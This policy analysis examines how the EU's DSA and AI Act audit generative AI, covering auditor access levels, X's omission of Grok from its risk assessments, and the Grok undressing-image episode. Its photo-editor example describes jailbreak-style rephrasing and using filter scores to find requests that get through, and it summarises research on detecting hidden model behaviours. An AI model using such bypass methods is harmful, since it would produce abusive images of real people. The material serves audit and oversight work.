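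Even if that argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment must cover the model itself, since everything from the training data to the ranking of sources affects the answers people get. Such an assessment would cover false or one-sided answers, but it would help less with a lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night and never triggers a web search. On the narrow reading, no platform auditor would have to examine that use, and the AI Act does not clearly require anyone else to.

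#### When is the first audit due?

The first audit report on ChatGPT is due around the end of 2027, a year after OpenAI's duties start, and OpenAI would have to publish it by about early April 2028.

The first audit will probably not cover a full year, because the auditor needs time to analyse the evidence and write the report. If that takes two months, the audited period would end in early November 2027, and a model released in December would not be covered until the second audit. OpenAI could also challenge its designation in court, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs.

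Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns the makers of any other assistant with live web search to expect the same treatment if enough people use it.

### What falls between the checks

#### A new model in an old feature

The DSA does not specify whether a new version of the model inside an existing feature counts as a new feature, which might need a risk assessment before launch. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that AI services change through frequent model updates and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them.

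Suppose a social network replaces its chatbot's model. The new model is no better at biology or hacking, so the developer treats it as similarly safe and skips outside tests under the Code. But the new model flatters users more and encourages them to keep talking. The social network regards it as the same chatbot and makes no new DSA assessment. The network may have replaced the model again by the time the auditor arrives.

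The auditor can still catch this afterwards, and must report a breach even if it lasted only part of the year. To do this, the auditor needs a reliable record of which model versions the platform used and when, and should ideally be able to rerun the old versions.

#### One model, many products

The model behind a social network's chatbot may also power a homework app, a dating coach and a customer service line, but the network's platform audit does not cover those products. The model's provider has to consider these uses when it assesses systemic risks under the AI Act, but that assessment concentrates on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Unless the homework app is itself a designated service, no outside party has to check whether it gives children harmful diet advice.

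#### Services below the threshold

The DSA's extra duties depend on a threshold of 45 million users, so a small change in user numbers can add or remove them. Roblox entered the top tier with 46.6 million users. PPC Land also gives the example of Stripchat, an adult video service. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and its extra duties stopped four months later.

A companion chatbot with ten million European users, most of them young, would be far below the DSA threshold and would have no platform audit. If its model was trained with 10^24 operations, it would also be below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the model's provider would have only the basic duties and need no outside evaluator. The chatbot would still have to tell people that they are talking to a machine and obey the bans, but nobody would have to check every year whether it harms its users.

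Growth alone might not change this. Lorente and Gardhouse explain that the DSA counts people as active users of a search engine if they see information that the service has indexed or presented in response to a query. A chatbot that never searches the web might have 100 million users in the EU, and on a strict reading none of them would count.

#### Risks that need both a model and a crowd

A danger that looks small in laboratory tests can become large when a platform deploys the model. If tests show that a model changes one vote in every 500 political conversations, the provider might reasonably consider the effect weak. But if 50 million voters each have one such conversation on a social network before an election, the model would change 100,000 votes.

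The provider knows how often the model persuades people but may not know how many people will use it for persuasion, while the platform knows its number of users but may never have measured persuasion. The platform's auditor can confirm that the platform considered elections, and the outside evaluator can confirm that the persuasion test was sound, even if nobody has multiplied the persuasion rate by the number of users. The same problem arises with fraud, where a model's skill at writing convincing messages matters most on a service with private messaging and millions of potential victims.

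### What the companies do twice

Documentation is the most obvious duplication. A company like OpenAI must describe the same system to the AI Office in a model report, to the Commission's DSA staff in a risk assessment, and to its platform auditor in a description of its internal controls. It can reuse the technical facts but must organise them differently each time. Burges Salmon warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly onto the AI Act framework" and expects companies' lawyers to spend much time working out which requirements overlap and which conflict.

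The cost of repeated paperwork is uncertain. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of the general compliance costs for a single large platform. They range from $150 million, from the research arm of a technology industry association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Repeated paperwork can account for only part of these figures.

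Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, is a second check that may be repeated, though the repeated tests often examine different things. The model's provider must do it, outside evaluators usually do it again, and the platform and its auditor may each do it too. An outside evaluator may use a version with few safeguards to find out what the model can do, while a platform auditor tests the finished product, including its filters, to find out what ordinary users can get from it. If the first test produces a forbidden image and the second doesn't, both results are useful.

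Incident reports overlap less. The DSA has no equivalent of the serious incident reports that model providers send to the AI Office, although it requires hosting services to alert the police or judicial authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. The greater risk is that an incident goes unreported. When a platform uses another company's model, the platform is likely to receive the first complaint from a user or a grieving family. The provider's reporting deadline starts only when the provider learns of the incident, and for an ordinary chatbot, neither the DSA nor the AI Act clearly obliges the platform to pass the complaint on.

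The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose the provider's tests miss a serious flaw one time in five. If another team is equally good and uses its own methods, both will miss the flaw only one time in 25. If the other team only reruns the provider's prompts, the risk stays close to one in five, and copying a technical description into a third template does not reduce it at all.

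The first platform audits offer some support for a second check by outside firms. According to Compact, nearly every report from the first year contained negative conclusions, so these firms did find breaches that the platforms' own controls had not prevented. The audits offer less support for a second round of AI tests, because the auditors rarely tested anything themselves.

### How could the two systems be joined?

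The simplest reform would be a common file for each model in a designated service. *AI Act and DSA* summarises a paper by Karathanasis, who recommends a "once only" principle under which companies would not report the same information repeatedly. The file could hold the model's description, version history and test results, and each law's risk assessment could refer to it. Companies would save work, and supervisors would no longer rely on different versions of the facts.

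The file would need sections with different access rights, because an accounting firm has no need for detailed results on biological weapons and every extra copy could leak. Supervisors also need the company's consent to use evidence gathered under one law to enforce the other. A company might agree to share a neutral description of its model but would be unwise to share test failures that could lead to a second fine, so unless the law changes, the file would probably contain the least interesting material.

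Karathanasis also wants a clearer classification of systemic risks, with guidance on how severe and probable each one is. The Commission could start by publishing a version of the table above and naming a lead document for every risk. For example, the DSA assessment could be the lead document for elections and minors, and the model report for weapons and loss of control. The Commission can already issue guidelines on reducing DSA risks, and its audit regulation requires auditors to take them into account. However, a company might treat the list as complete and ignore new risks. For risks that depend on both a model and a large number of users, the guidelines would have to require a joint estimate, such as the number of votes a persuasive chatbot might change.

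The independence rules for auditors make it hard to get such an estimate through joint testing. A laboratory that tested Grok for xAI before release would probably have to wait a year before working on X's platform audit, because the two companies are connected. Relaxing the rule would bring in scarce expertise but would let evaluators audit their own earlier work. It would be better to use different laboratories and have them agree on common measurements.

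The rules should specify when a model update requires a new assessment. The Commission could issue guidance that replacing the model in a major feature requires a short DSA assessment if the new version behaves measurably differently, for instance if it refuses dangerous requests less often or keeps minors talking longer. Companies would object that they update models constantly and that reviewing every change would delay safety fixes as well as new features. Urgent fixes could go ahead and be assessed afterwards. Stopping companies from splitting a large change into many small ones would be harder, so each new version should be compared with the last version they assessed, however many updates have happened since.

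Auditors could also make better use of warnings issued under the AI Act. The audit regulation lists some outside sources that can give an auditor reasonable doubts and so make tests compulsory. The Commission could add alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel and serious incidents to that list. The list is open-ended, so auditors can already use these warnings without an amendment. But they cannot act on a confidential incident report they have not seen, so the platform would have to disclose any incident involving its service to them.

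For ChatGPT, the Commission should publish its designation decision and state whether chat is a related system. Including chat would make a court challenge likely, because OpenAI could argue that a law about other people's content does not cover text the model generates. If the Commission left the question open, the auditor would have to choose a scope before starting work, and OpenAI, which pays for the audit, would have an interest in a narrow one.

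These proposals don't help the users of a companion chatbot that falls below both thresholds. Lawmakers could require a risk assessment from any chatbot that many children use, regardless of its size, and reserve yearly audits for the largest. They would have to keep the burden small. Verfassungsblog cites a study of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones. The DSA avoids some of that problem by confining its heaviest duties to the biggest services, but this also leaves the companion chatbot unchecked.

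## Can a platform's auditor see inside the model?

A platform's auditor can test a model through the finished product and read whatever the platform holds about it. If the platform made the model itself, the auditor can also ask for the internals that the outputs don't show: weights (the numbers a model learns in training), activations (the values it computes while handling a request), training data, training records and internal test results. If the platform bought the model, most of this material belongs to another company, which has no direct duty to the auditor.

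### Levels of access

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and look at the answers. Grey-box access adds some signals, such as the score a safety filter gives each request. White-box access gives full access to the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as documents, logs and training data, which an auditor can supplement with staff interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box, grey-box and white-box access as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate. An auditor could therefore read every training record without being able to query the model.

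Papers define the categories of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts custom fine-tuning as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box access. Audit reports should therefore list what the auditor received instead of just naming the category.

Suppose a social network's AI photo editor rejects requests to undress people in photographs. The auditor wants to know whether this safeguard still works when users rephrase the request, for example by calling the result a medical illustration or by writing in Estonian.

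An auditor who sees only the model's outputs can send rephrased requests and count how many succeed. One forbidden image proves that the safeguard can fail, and a large sample shows roughly how often. But the auditor cannot prove that no phrasing would succeed, and may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that limits on the number of requests can prevent statistically significant results. If one rephrased request in 2,000 succeeds, the auditor needs about 6,000 independent attempts, or two months at 100 requests a day, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

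Extra signals speed up the search for requests that get past the filter. Suppose the filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. A user can't distinguish a request that scores 0.51 from one that scores 0.99, because the editor refuses both. An auditor who sees the scores can start with requests just above 0.5 and vary them until one gets through. The auditor still cannot tell from the scores why the developer chose 0.5, or whether it already knew about the weakness.

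With the weights and activations, the auditor can calculate which changes to a request would weaken the refusal most. The auditor can also compare the activations for plain and rephrased requests, or retrain the model slightly to see how easily the safeguard can be removed. These tests give better evidence about the worst case, but they cannot prove that no bypass exists. Tests on a copy of the model without the platform's own filters also cannot show how often ordinary users get past the safeguard.

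Documents and staff can show whether the developer tested the model with rephrased requests, in which languages, and whether it released the model despite bad results. These sources are the best evidence of what a company knew and when, which matters for judging whether a platform assessed its risks diligently. But the records may be wrong or describe an older version, so the auditor would have to repeat some of the tests.

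### Does deeper access lead to better audits?

Two 2024 papers differ on how much access an audit needs. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks and interpret a model more thoroughly, and that documentation helps them design better tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works with any kind of model and gives concrete evidence of how a system behaves, while overly broad access can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. The two positions may be compatible, since black-box access could be necessary but insufficient.

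*AuditBench* (2026) compared the methods directly. It measured how often an AI agent, given various auditing tools, correctly identified hidden behaviours in language models that rarely disclosed them. Black-box tools with added software to organise the queries performed best. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with one group of models but made almost no difference with another.

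These results weaken the case for giving every auditor the weights, but they don't show that weights are useless. The agent was looking for unknown behaviours in language models, whereas the photo editor's auditor already knows what to look for and wants to measure how often the editor fails. White-box methods may also improve, and *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that deeper access will become more important as evaluators reach the limits of black-box testing. For the photo editor, unlimited queries and the developer's test records would probably answer most of the auditor's questions.

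### What the law lets each party see

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers still decide how much access outsiders get to advanced models. EU law gives several parties a right to more access than developers choose to give.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can obtain | Can they go to an unrelated model supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform auditor | DSA Article 37(2) and the audit regulation | Data, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises, as far as the audit requires | Only through the platform |
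| Commission, under the DSA | DSA Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Data, explanations of algorithms, inspections, and access to databases and algorithms | Yes, for information and inspections |
| Vetted researchers | DSA Article 40(4) | Data for research on the DSA's systemic risks and the measures against them | No |
| AI Office, over models | AI Act Article 92 | Access to the model, including weights and source code | Yes |
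| AI Office, over AI systems | AI Act Article 75a(6) and (7) | Access to the system and explanations of it, with help from outside experts and auditors | Only if the supplier also provides the system; otherwise under Article 92 |

#### The platform auditor

The European Commission's audit regulation entitles the auditor to "all data necessary for the performance of the audit". The regulation does not mention model weights, but this wording is broad enough to include them if the platform has them and the auditor can show a need. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, so the auditor first decides what is necessary. If the platform disagrees, the two parties use the dispute procedure in their contract.

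The Commission could also treat a platform's refusal to cooperate as a breach of Article 37 and fine the platform.

The regulation also covers misleading test environments. A test version of the photo editor with a stricter filter than the public version counts as a misstatement, even if the difference is accidental. The auditor can check for this by sending the same requests to both versions.

#### The Commission and vetted researchers

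Under Article 40, the Commission can request data and ask a platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the article, shows that this duty also covers search engines, so it will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Article 69 lets the Commission enter premises, copy records and question staff. Under Article 72, it can order access to a platform's databases and algorithms and appoint its own experts and auditors. The platform has no say in these appointments, but the DSA sets no schedule for them.

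According to the Council of the European Union's text of the DSA, the Commission can also request information from any business outside the platform that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, and inspect that business's premises. This could include a model supplier, which the Commission could fine up to 1% of its turnover for misleading answers. The text explicitly includes platform auditors, so the Commission can ask them what they saw. But under Article 72, the Commission can order only the designated service's provider to give access to algorithms.

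Vetted researchers have a narrower right to data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. They request data through the national regulator where the platform is established. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

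A platform that rents a model can truthfully tell researchers that it does not have the weights, so they would do better to ask for records of blocked and completed edits, which the platform should have. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers have a separate right to data that anyone can see on a designated service's interface.

#### The AI Office

The AI Office has the clearest right to see inside a model. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, this includes access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot slow the tests down. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for.

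Under Article 92, as the European Commission publishes it, a request for access must state its purpose and reasons. The AI Office can also carry out an evaluation only if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating systemic risks as the AI Act defines them. If neither applies, it cannot use Article 92 to examine the photo editor's model.

For AI systems, the AI Office has a more general power under Article 75a(6). It can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. Under Article 75a(7), it can also appoint outside auditors to help with monitoring. Neither paragraph mentions weights, unlike the implementing regulation for models. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules, but otherwise bears them itself.

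### When the platform bought the model

If the social network bought the photo editor's model from an unrelated developer, the auditor has to send every request to the network, because the network has the duty to cooperate.

| What the auditor wants | How strong is the claim? |
|---|---|
| Test access to the finished editor | Strong, because the network runs it |
| The network's logs, filter scores and record of model versions | Strong |
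| Documents the supplier has given the network | Strong, because the network holds them |
| The supplier's internal test results | Uncertain: the network must help, but may have no power over the supplier |
| The model's weights and training data | Weak, unless the contract provides for access |

The uncertainty comes from the wording of the European Commission's audit regulation. A platform must help its auditor get information held by a "third-party contracted by the audited provider". Examples in the regulation's introductory text include suppliers of algorithms for recommender and advertising systems, so a supplier of an image model should count too. But that text refers only to "facilitating access" to data related to the platform's operations, so records of how the developer trained a model for thousands of customers may not qualify.

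Another provision requires the platform to give access to the systems, staff and premises of "any relevant sub-contractors". A company that moderates posts for the platform is clearly one, but it is less clear that a developer selling a standard model is. If the developer does count, the platform would need to secure these rights before signing the contract, because it cannot grant access to the developer's premises on its own.

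A supplier's refusal to provide information should still have consequences for the platform. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance without that information, it has to explain why. The published report would then show that the auditor could not verify the platform's safeguard, which gives the platform a good reason to negotiate a better contract with the supplier.

#### What the supplier must hand over

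Article 53 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires the documentation for downstream companies to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to enable them to meet their duties under the Act.

ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date, and how it interacts with other software. The annex does not require the supplier to pass on its evaluation results, which belong in the fuller documentation that Article 53 reserves for the authorities. The photo editor's auditor could therefore learn from the mandatory documents that the supplier forbids sexual images of real people, but not how often the model still makes them.

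Article 53 also mentions only duties under the AI Act, so a supplier could say that a DSA audit is not its concern. Recital 101 is wider and refers to obligations "under this or other regulations", which would include the DSA. But as with the presumption of compliance, a recital cannot add a duty that the article leaves out.

If the network buys a finished photo editor, the documentation goes to the editor's maker, and the network may never see it. Margoni and King (2026) describe how the Act gives sensitive information to narrow audiences in confidence and publishes only what public accountability requires. A platform auditor is not among those audiences.

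Providers of free open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model has systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. But they must publish the weights to qualify for this exemption, so an auditor can download the model and examine it without anyone's permission. The auditor would then have white-box access but might know very little about how the developer tested the model.

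#### What a contract can add

A platform can ask its supplier for much more than the legal minimum. For the photo editor, the most useful terms would be:

- test access for the auditor without the usual request limits
- permission to try to get round the safeguards, which the supplier's acceptable use policy may forbid
- results of the supplier's own tests with rephrased requests
- notice of every model update, and access to old versions during the audit
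- a named engineer who answers the auditor's questions

A supplier that will not hand over its test results could instead run the auditor's prompts on its own computers while the auditor watches. This protects the model, but the auditor has to make sure the supplier runs the same version the public uses.

Large platforms have some bargaining power because they are valuable customers. However, only a few developers make the most capable models, and they have little reason to accept separate demands from each platform's auditor. The Commission could help by publishing standard contract terms, so that each platform would not have to negotiate its own.

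### Trade secrets and security

Confidentiality gives a platform little reason to withhold information from its own auditor. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires auditors to protect confidential information, including information from third parties, but this must not harm the audit. A model supplier has a stronger case for withholding information, because its duty to inform downstream companies under Article 53 of the AI Act is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

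Authorities can see more because the law binds them to secrecy. Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Platform auditors work under the DSA, so they would have to rely on its Article 37 and their contracts instead.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how Germany's Federal Supreme Court handled a similar conflict in a 2024 competition case. The court required disclosure of trade secrets to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", and weighed the needs of the investigation against the company's interest in secrecy. The ruling does not govern DSA audits, but its test is useful. An auditor can usually find out whether the photo editor fails on rephrased requests by querying it, without seeing the weights. But queries cannot reveal what the supplier knew before the launch,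 so the auditor would need the supplier's test results for that.

Security is another reason to limit access. The supplier cannot recall stolen weights, and a list of phrases that defeat the filter would help abusers as well as auditors. The auditor can inspect such material at the supplier's offices and put only the failure rate in the public report. The Commission should receive the full details, because otherwise nobody could check the auditor's work.

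### Voluntary access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have given outside evaluators deeper access than a platform auditor can count on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

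OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation wide access, while OpenAI's spreads the work among four. Four teams can bring different methods, but they may miss a problem that none of them agreed to examine. Both companies can redact what the public sees, much as a platform can redact its audit report, but a platform must send the Commission the full report. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, so their model reports should include any available reports from outside evaluators. However, no EU law requires them to keep these teams.

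The auditor for the first platform audit of ChatGPT could read the findings of OpenAI's assessors and repeat the most important tests. Hiring one of those assessors as the auditor would be harder, because the DSA bars firms that have recently sold the company related services.

### Do accounting firms have the skills?

Accounting firms did most of the first platform audits, and much of the work suits them. They can draw a sample, trace a decision through company records and spot conflicts between documents. But they may not recognise a badly designed AI test. If a developer's records show no failures in 5,000 requests, an accountant can confirm the number, but a specialist would also ask how many of the requests were rephrased and whether all of them were in English.

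Under the European Commission's audit regulation, the platform must check that its auditor is competent. Evidence can include practical experience, academic work, publications and previous audits. The regulation mentions expertise in algorithmic systems, such as recommender systems, but does not require an exam or specific experience with generative AI. When several organisations share an audit, the audit report must state who was responsible for each part, so readers can at least check whether a specialist tested the AI features.

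Deeper access would widen the skills gap, because almost any audit team could learn to send rephrased requests, but working with activations takes machine learning researchers. More tools do not always help. For one group of models in *AuditBench*, 9 of 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An accounting firm that had a model's weights but no specialists could spend a lot of money without learning anything about the model.

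AI may make black-box testing cheaper. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit medical prediction models, including some in which they had planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra could run code that queried a model, but could not see the model's weights or files or use the internet. Flawed and sound models replied in the same format, so the format did not reveal which were flawed. The researchers also recorded every query and checked for attempts to look inside the model.

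An accounting firm could use a similar agent to try thousands of rephrased requests on a photo editor. Specialists would still have to judge the results, and the auditor of ChatGPT would have to consider whether an OpenAI model is independent enough for the job.

The same method could test human auditors. In a test environment, someone could weaken the photo editor's filter in a few languages and see whether the audit team finds the flaw. The team should also examine some versions with no planted flaw, to show how often it raises false alarms. The DSA does not require such a test, and a platform has little reason to pay for one that might disqualify the auditor it prefers.

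## What have the published risk assessments and audits said about generative AI?

The published reports contain very little about generative AI. Designated services published a first round of audits in late 2024 and a second in late 2025. In the clearest case, X had produced three yearly risk assessments by December 2026 without assessing Grok in any of them. Its first auditor told it to assess every current part of the platform. X declined and hired another auditor, which gave no conclusion on the matter.

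*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the conclusions of all nineteen first-round audits on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The table combines that review with X's own reports.

| Service and audit | Conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 | Finding most relevant to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2023–24 (FTI Consulting) | Two negative, one positive with comments, one withheld | X should assess every current part of the platform and label generated content |
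| X, 2024–25 (BDO) | Withheld, except on keeping records | No conclusion on how X assessed or reduced its risks |
| Google Search, first round (EY) | None negative or withheld | Google should clarify when a new feature needs an assessment before launch |
| Booking.com, first round (Deloitte) | None negative or withheld | Same advice as for Google |
| AliExpress, first round (KPMG) | Withheld | Same advice as for Google |
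| Bing, first round | None negative or withheld | None in Albert's review |
| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first round | Withheld | None in Albert's review |

Albert does not describe a test of a generative model in any of the nineteen audits. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that matched the DSA's formal requirements. The confidential versions may describe more testing, but a favourable conclusion on Bing, for example, does not show that anyone examined its AI-written summaries.

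### X's risk assessment without Grok

X's third risk assessment (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. It consists of 13 separate assessments, on subjects from terrorist content to gender-based violence. X lists features such as posts, live video, audio rooms and the notes users add to misleading posts, but does not list Grok.

X's risk assessment treats generative AI only as something people use to make material that they then post. X acknowledges that AI tools increase the risk of illegal content, copyright infringement and gender-based violence, and says it enforces the same rules however someone made the content. That is reasonable for posts, but Grok makes images itself, and a rule about posts has no effect until the image exists. X also assessed risks to elections without considering what Grok might tell voters.

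*From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society networks Liberties and EPD, examines how the second round of risk assessments handled elections and public debate. One of its four benchmarks is whether a company looks for risks in the structure of its own service or only in other people's misuse of it. X considers only misuse in its treatment of generative AI.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a related system. The DSA requires X to assess both, so it makes little difference which company built the chatbot. X may have believed that Grok was outside its assessment because xAI makes it, but Vergnolle rejects that reading.

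#### How X rated the risks

X scores the inherent risk, which is the risk without any safeguards, and multiplies it by a score for the strength of its controls to get the residual risk. "Defined" controls are documented and repeatable. "Managed" controls also have regular quality checks and an established way to correct weaknesses.

| Risk | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
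| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including intimate images | High | Defined | Medium |
| Elections and public debate | Medium | Defined | Medium |
| Public health and wellbeing | Medium | Defined | Low |

X gave child sexual abuse material and gender-based violence the same inherent risk rating. After controls, the risk of child sexual abuse material was rated "low" because X rated its controls for that material more highly. It rated its controls for gender-based violence lower because it did not search proactively for nude images shared without consent.

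X gave elections and public health the same ratings for inherent risk and quality of controls, but rated the residual risk as medium for one and low for the other. X does not explain the difference, which may come from rounding the underlying scores.

The method also works poorly for an image generator. X bases its estimate of how widely a harm spreads partly on how many users report it. Child sexual abuse material makes up a small share of reports, so X rated its reach as "moderate". Someone who asks a chatbot for such an image has no reason to report it, and the child in the picture may never see it.

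Several of X's controls work only on images that somebody has already identified. X compares uploads with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. That year it also connected its systems to StopNCII, which does the same for intimate images. An image that Grok has just made has no fingerprint in any database, and X can add one only after finding the image. X also mentions scanning tools that may recognise new images, but it has redacted the explanation of how they work.

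In its risk assessment, which described the service around 30 June 2025, X wrote that no particular incident had changed the risk of child sexual abuse material during the year. Within months, users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The assessment could not have recorded that episode, but the DSA also requires platforms to consider foreseeable harm, and X had already written that AI tools were increasing the risk.

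#### What the redactions could hide

X removed most of its enforcement figures from the public version, along with its planned measures against illegal content. The missing passages could mention Grok, but they probably don't include a full assessment of it, because the titles of all 13 assessments are visible and none concerns Grok.

X may also have written a separate assessment before launching Grok's features and sent it only to regulators. X describes a process for identifying features that need such an assessment, but does not name any feature that went through it. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, the investigation covers whether X prepared this assessment for Grok and submitted it to the Commission.

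### X's two auditors

X's first published audit report covers August 2023 to August 2024. The auditor, FTI, gave two negative conclusions, one on whether X had considered how its algorithms, content moderation, advertising and data practices affect each risk, and one on X's measures to reduce those risks. Its conclusion on the basic duty to assess risks was "positive with comments", even though it found that X had missed the legal deadline. FTI gave no conclusion on the duty to keep supporting documents for the assessments because it could not confirm that X had kept them.

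FTI recommended that X include "all current platform elements" in its risk assessments, which would have covered Grok, and that it identify and label generated or manipulated content. Grok first appeared on X during the audited year, but in its section on the duty to assess risks, FTI recorded no notable changes to the audited systems. The risk assessment FTI examined dated from September 2023, before xAI released Grok.

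FTI's team included a data scientist who had built and assessed machine learning models. For the risk assessment, however, the team relied on public information, written statements from X, internal documents and interviews with staff. X said it had assessed its data practices separately, but FTI never saw that assessment. FTI also reported collecting less evidence in some areas because X considered information commercially or legally privileged.

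FTI did test some simpler parts of the service. For example, X had stated that its form for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. An equivalent test of Grok would have been to ask it for forbidden images and count how often it produced them.

X responded formally to FTI in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Albert reports that X refused to carry out the recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. A year later, X planned to evaluate its labels for manipulated media, but labels would not have stopped Grok from making the images. A risk assessment of every part of the platform would at least have required X to consider how people might misuse Grok, more than a year before they did so on a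 large scale.

#### BDO's audit

Only two of the nineteen services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds. X replaced the consulting firm FTI with the accounting firm BDO.

X's second audit report covers 75 duties. BDO concluded, sometimes with comments, that X had complied with 51 of them. For another 14, including the duty to explain algorithms to regulators on request, it examined only the design of X's procedures because no relevant case had arisen. It withheld its conclusion on the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. Those 10 included the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

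BDO still called its overall opinion "negative", but said it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the 10 missing conclusions. This use of "negative" is odd because the audit regulation reserves it for cases where the auditor has found at least one breach. X's two negative opinions therefore mean different things, since FTI found that X had broken the rules, while BDO could not judge whether X had complied with some of them.

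The two firms also differed on protecting minors. FTI found that X lacked sufficient controls to keep minors safe and relied on the age users gave when they signed up. BDO concluded that X complied with the same duty, at least with comments. X may have improved in between, or the firms may have applied different benchmarks.

#### Should auditors withhold conclusions during an investigation?

BDO followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating.

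The stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. BDO wrote that it did not have enough documentation on the reasons for the Commission's case to design proper tests. Albert suspects that firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Auditors can almost never see all the evidence, though, and FTI reached conclusions on X while the Commission was investigating it. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows auditors to withhold conclusions because of an ongoing investigation. Withholding them also leaves the platforms that most need an independent check without one, possibly for years if a company appeals. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

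A reasonable compromise would be for the auditor to publish its tests and findings on a disputed duty and explain how the Commission's evidence might change its conclusion. For example, the auditor could report how often a chatbot produced forbidden images without deciding whether the platform had broken the law.

### The report due on the Grok images

BDO's audit period ended on 30 June 2025, and X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives 1 September as the date the audit was finished. If X kept to the same timetable, its third audit covers July 2025 to June 2026, which includes the whole Grok image episode. X would then have had to publish the audit report and its new risk assessment by about 1 December 2026.

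No public copy of either document could be found in early December. On 3 December, Vergnolle counted three annual reports by X, which matches its risk assessments from 2023, 2024 and 2025. X may not have missed the deadline, because its three months to publish start only when it receives the audit report, and the auditor may have finished later in the year than in 2025.

Even when the audit report for the relevant year appears, it may not answer the most important question, which is how well X assessed and reduced Grok's risks. The Commission added Grok to its case against X in January 2026, so an auditor that follows the industry guidance would withhold its conclusions on this.

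X's risk assessment could be more useful, since the industry guidance doesn't apply to it. But if X again describes its service as it stood around 30 June, readers may learn about the safeguards X added after the episode but little about those it had when the feature launched. The assessment would be most informative if it gave the date of each change to Grok and the number of forbidden images before and after.

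X's sister company, xAI, promises in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) to carry out a full systemic risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year, with smaller evaluations in between where appropriate. X's 2025 risk assessment did not mention Grok or any tests by xAI. Readers cannot tell whether the people assessing X's risks had seen xAI's results, or whether xAI had measured what ordinary X users could get Grok to do.

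An auditor who treated Grok as part of X would also have had good reason to ask about staffing, including who was responsible for Grok's safeguards. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X's risk assessment describes its content moderators at length, but they deal with posts.

### Are the audits improving?

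KPMG found that every first-round audit report contained at least one remark, meaning a comment or a negative or withheld conclusion. It also found that results were better in the second round.

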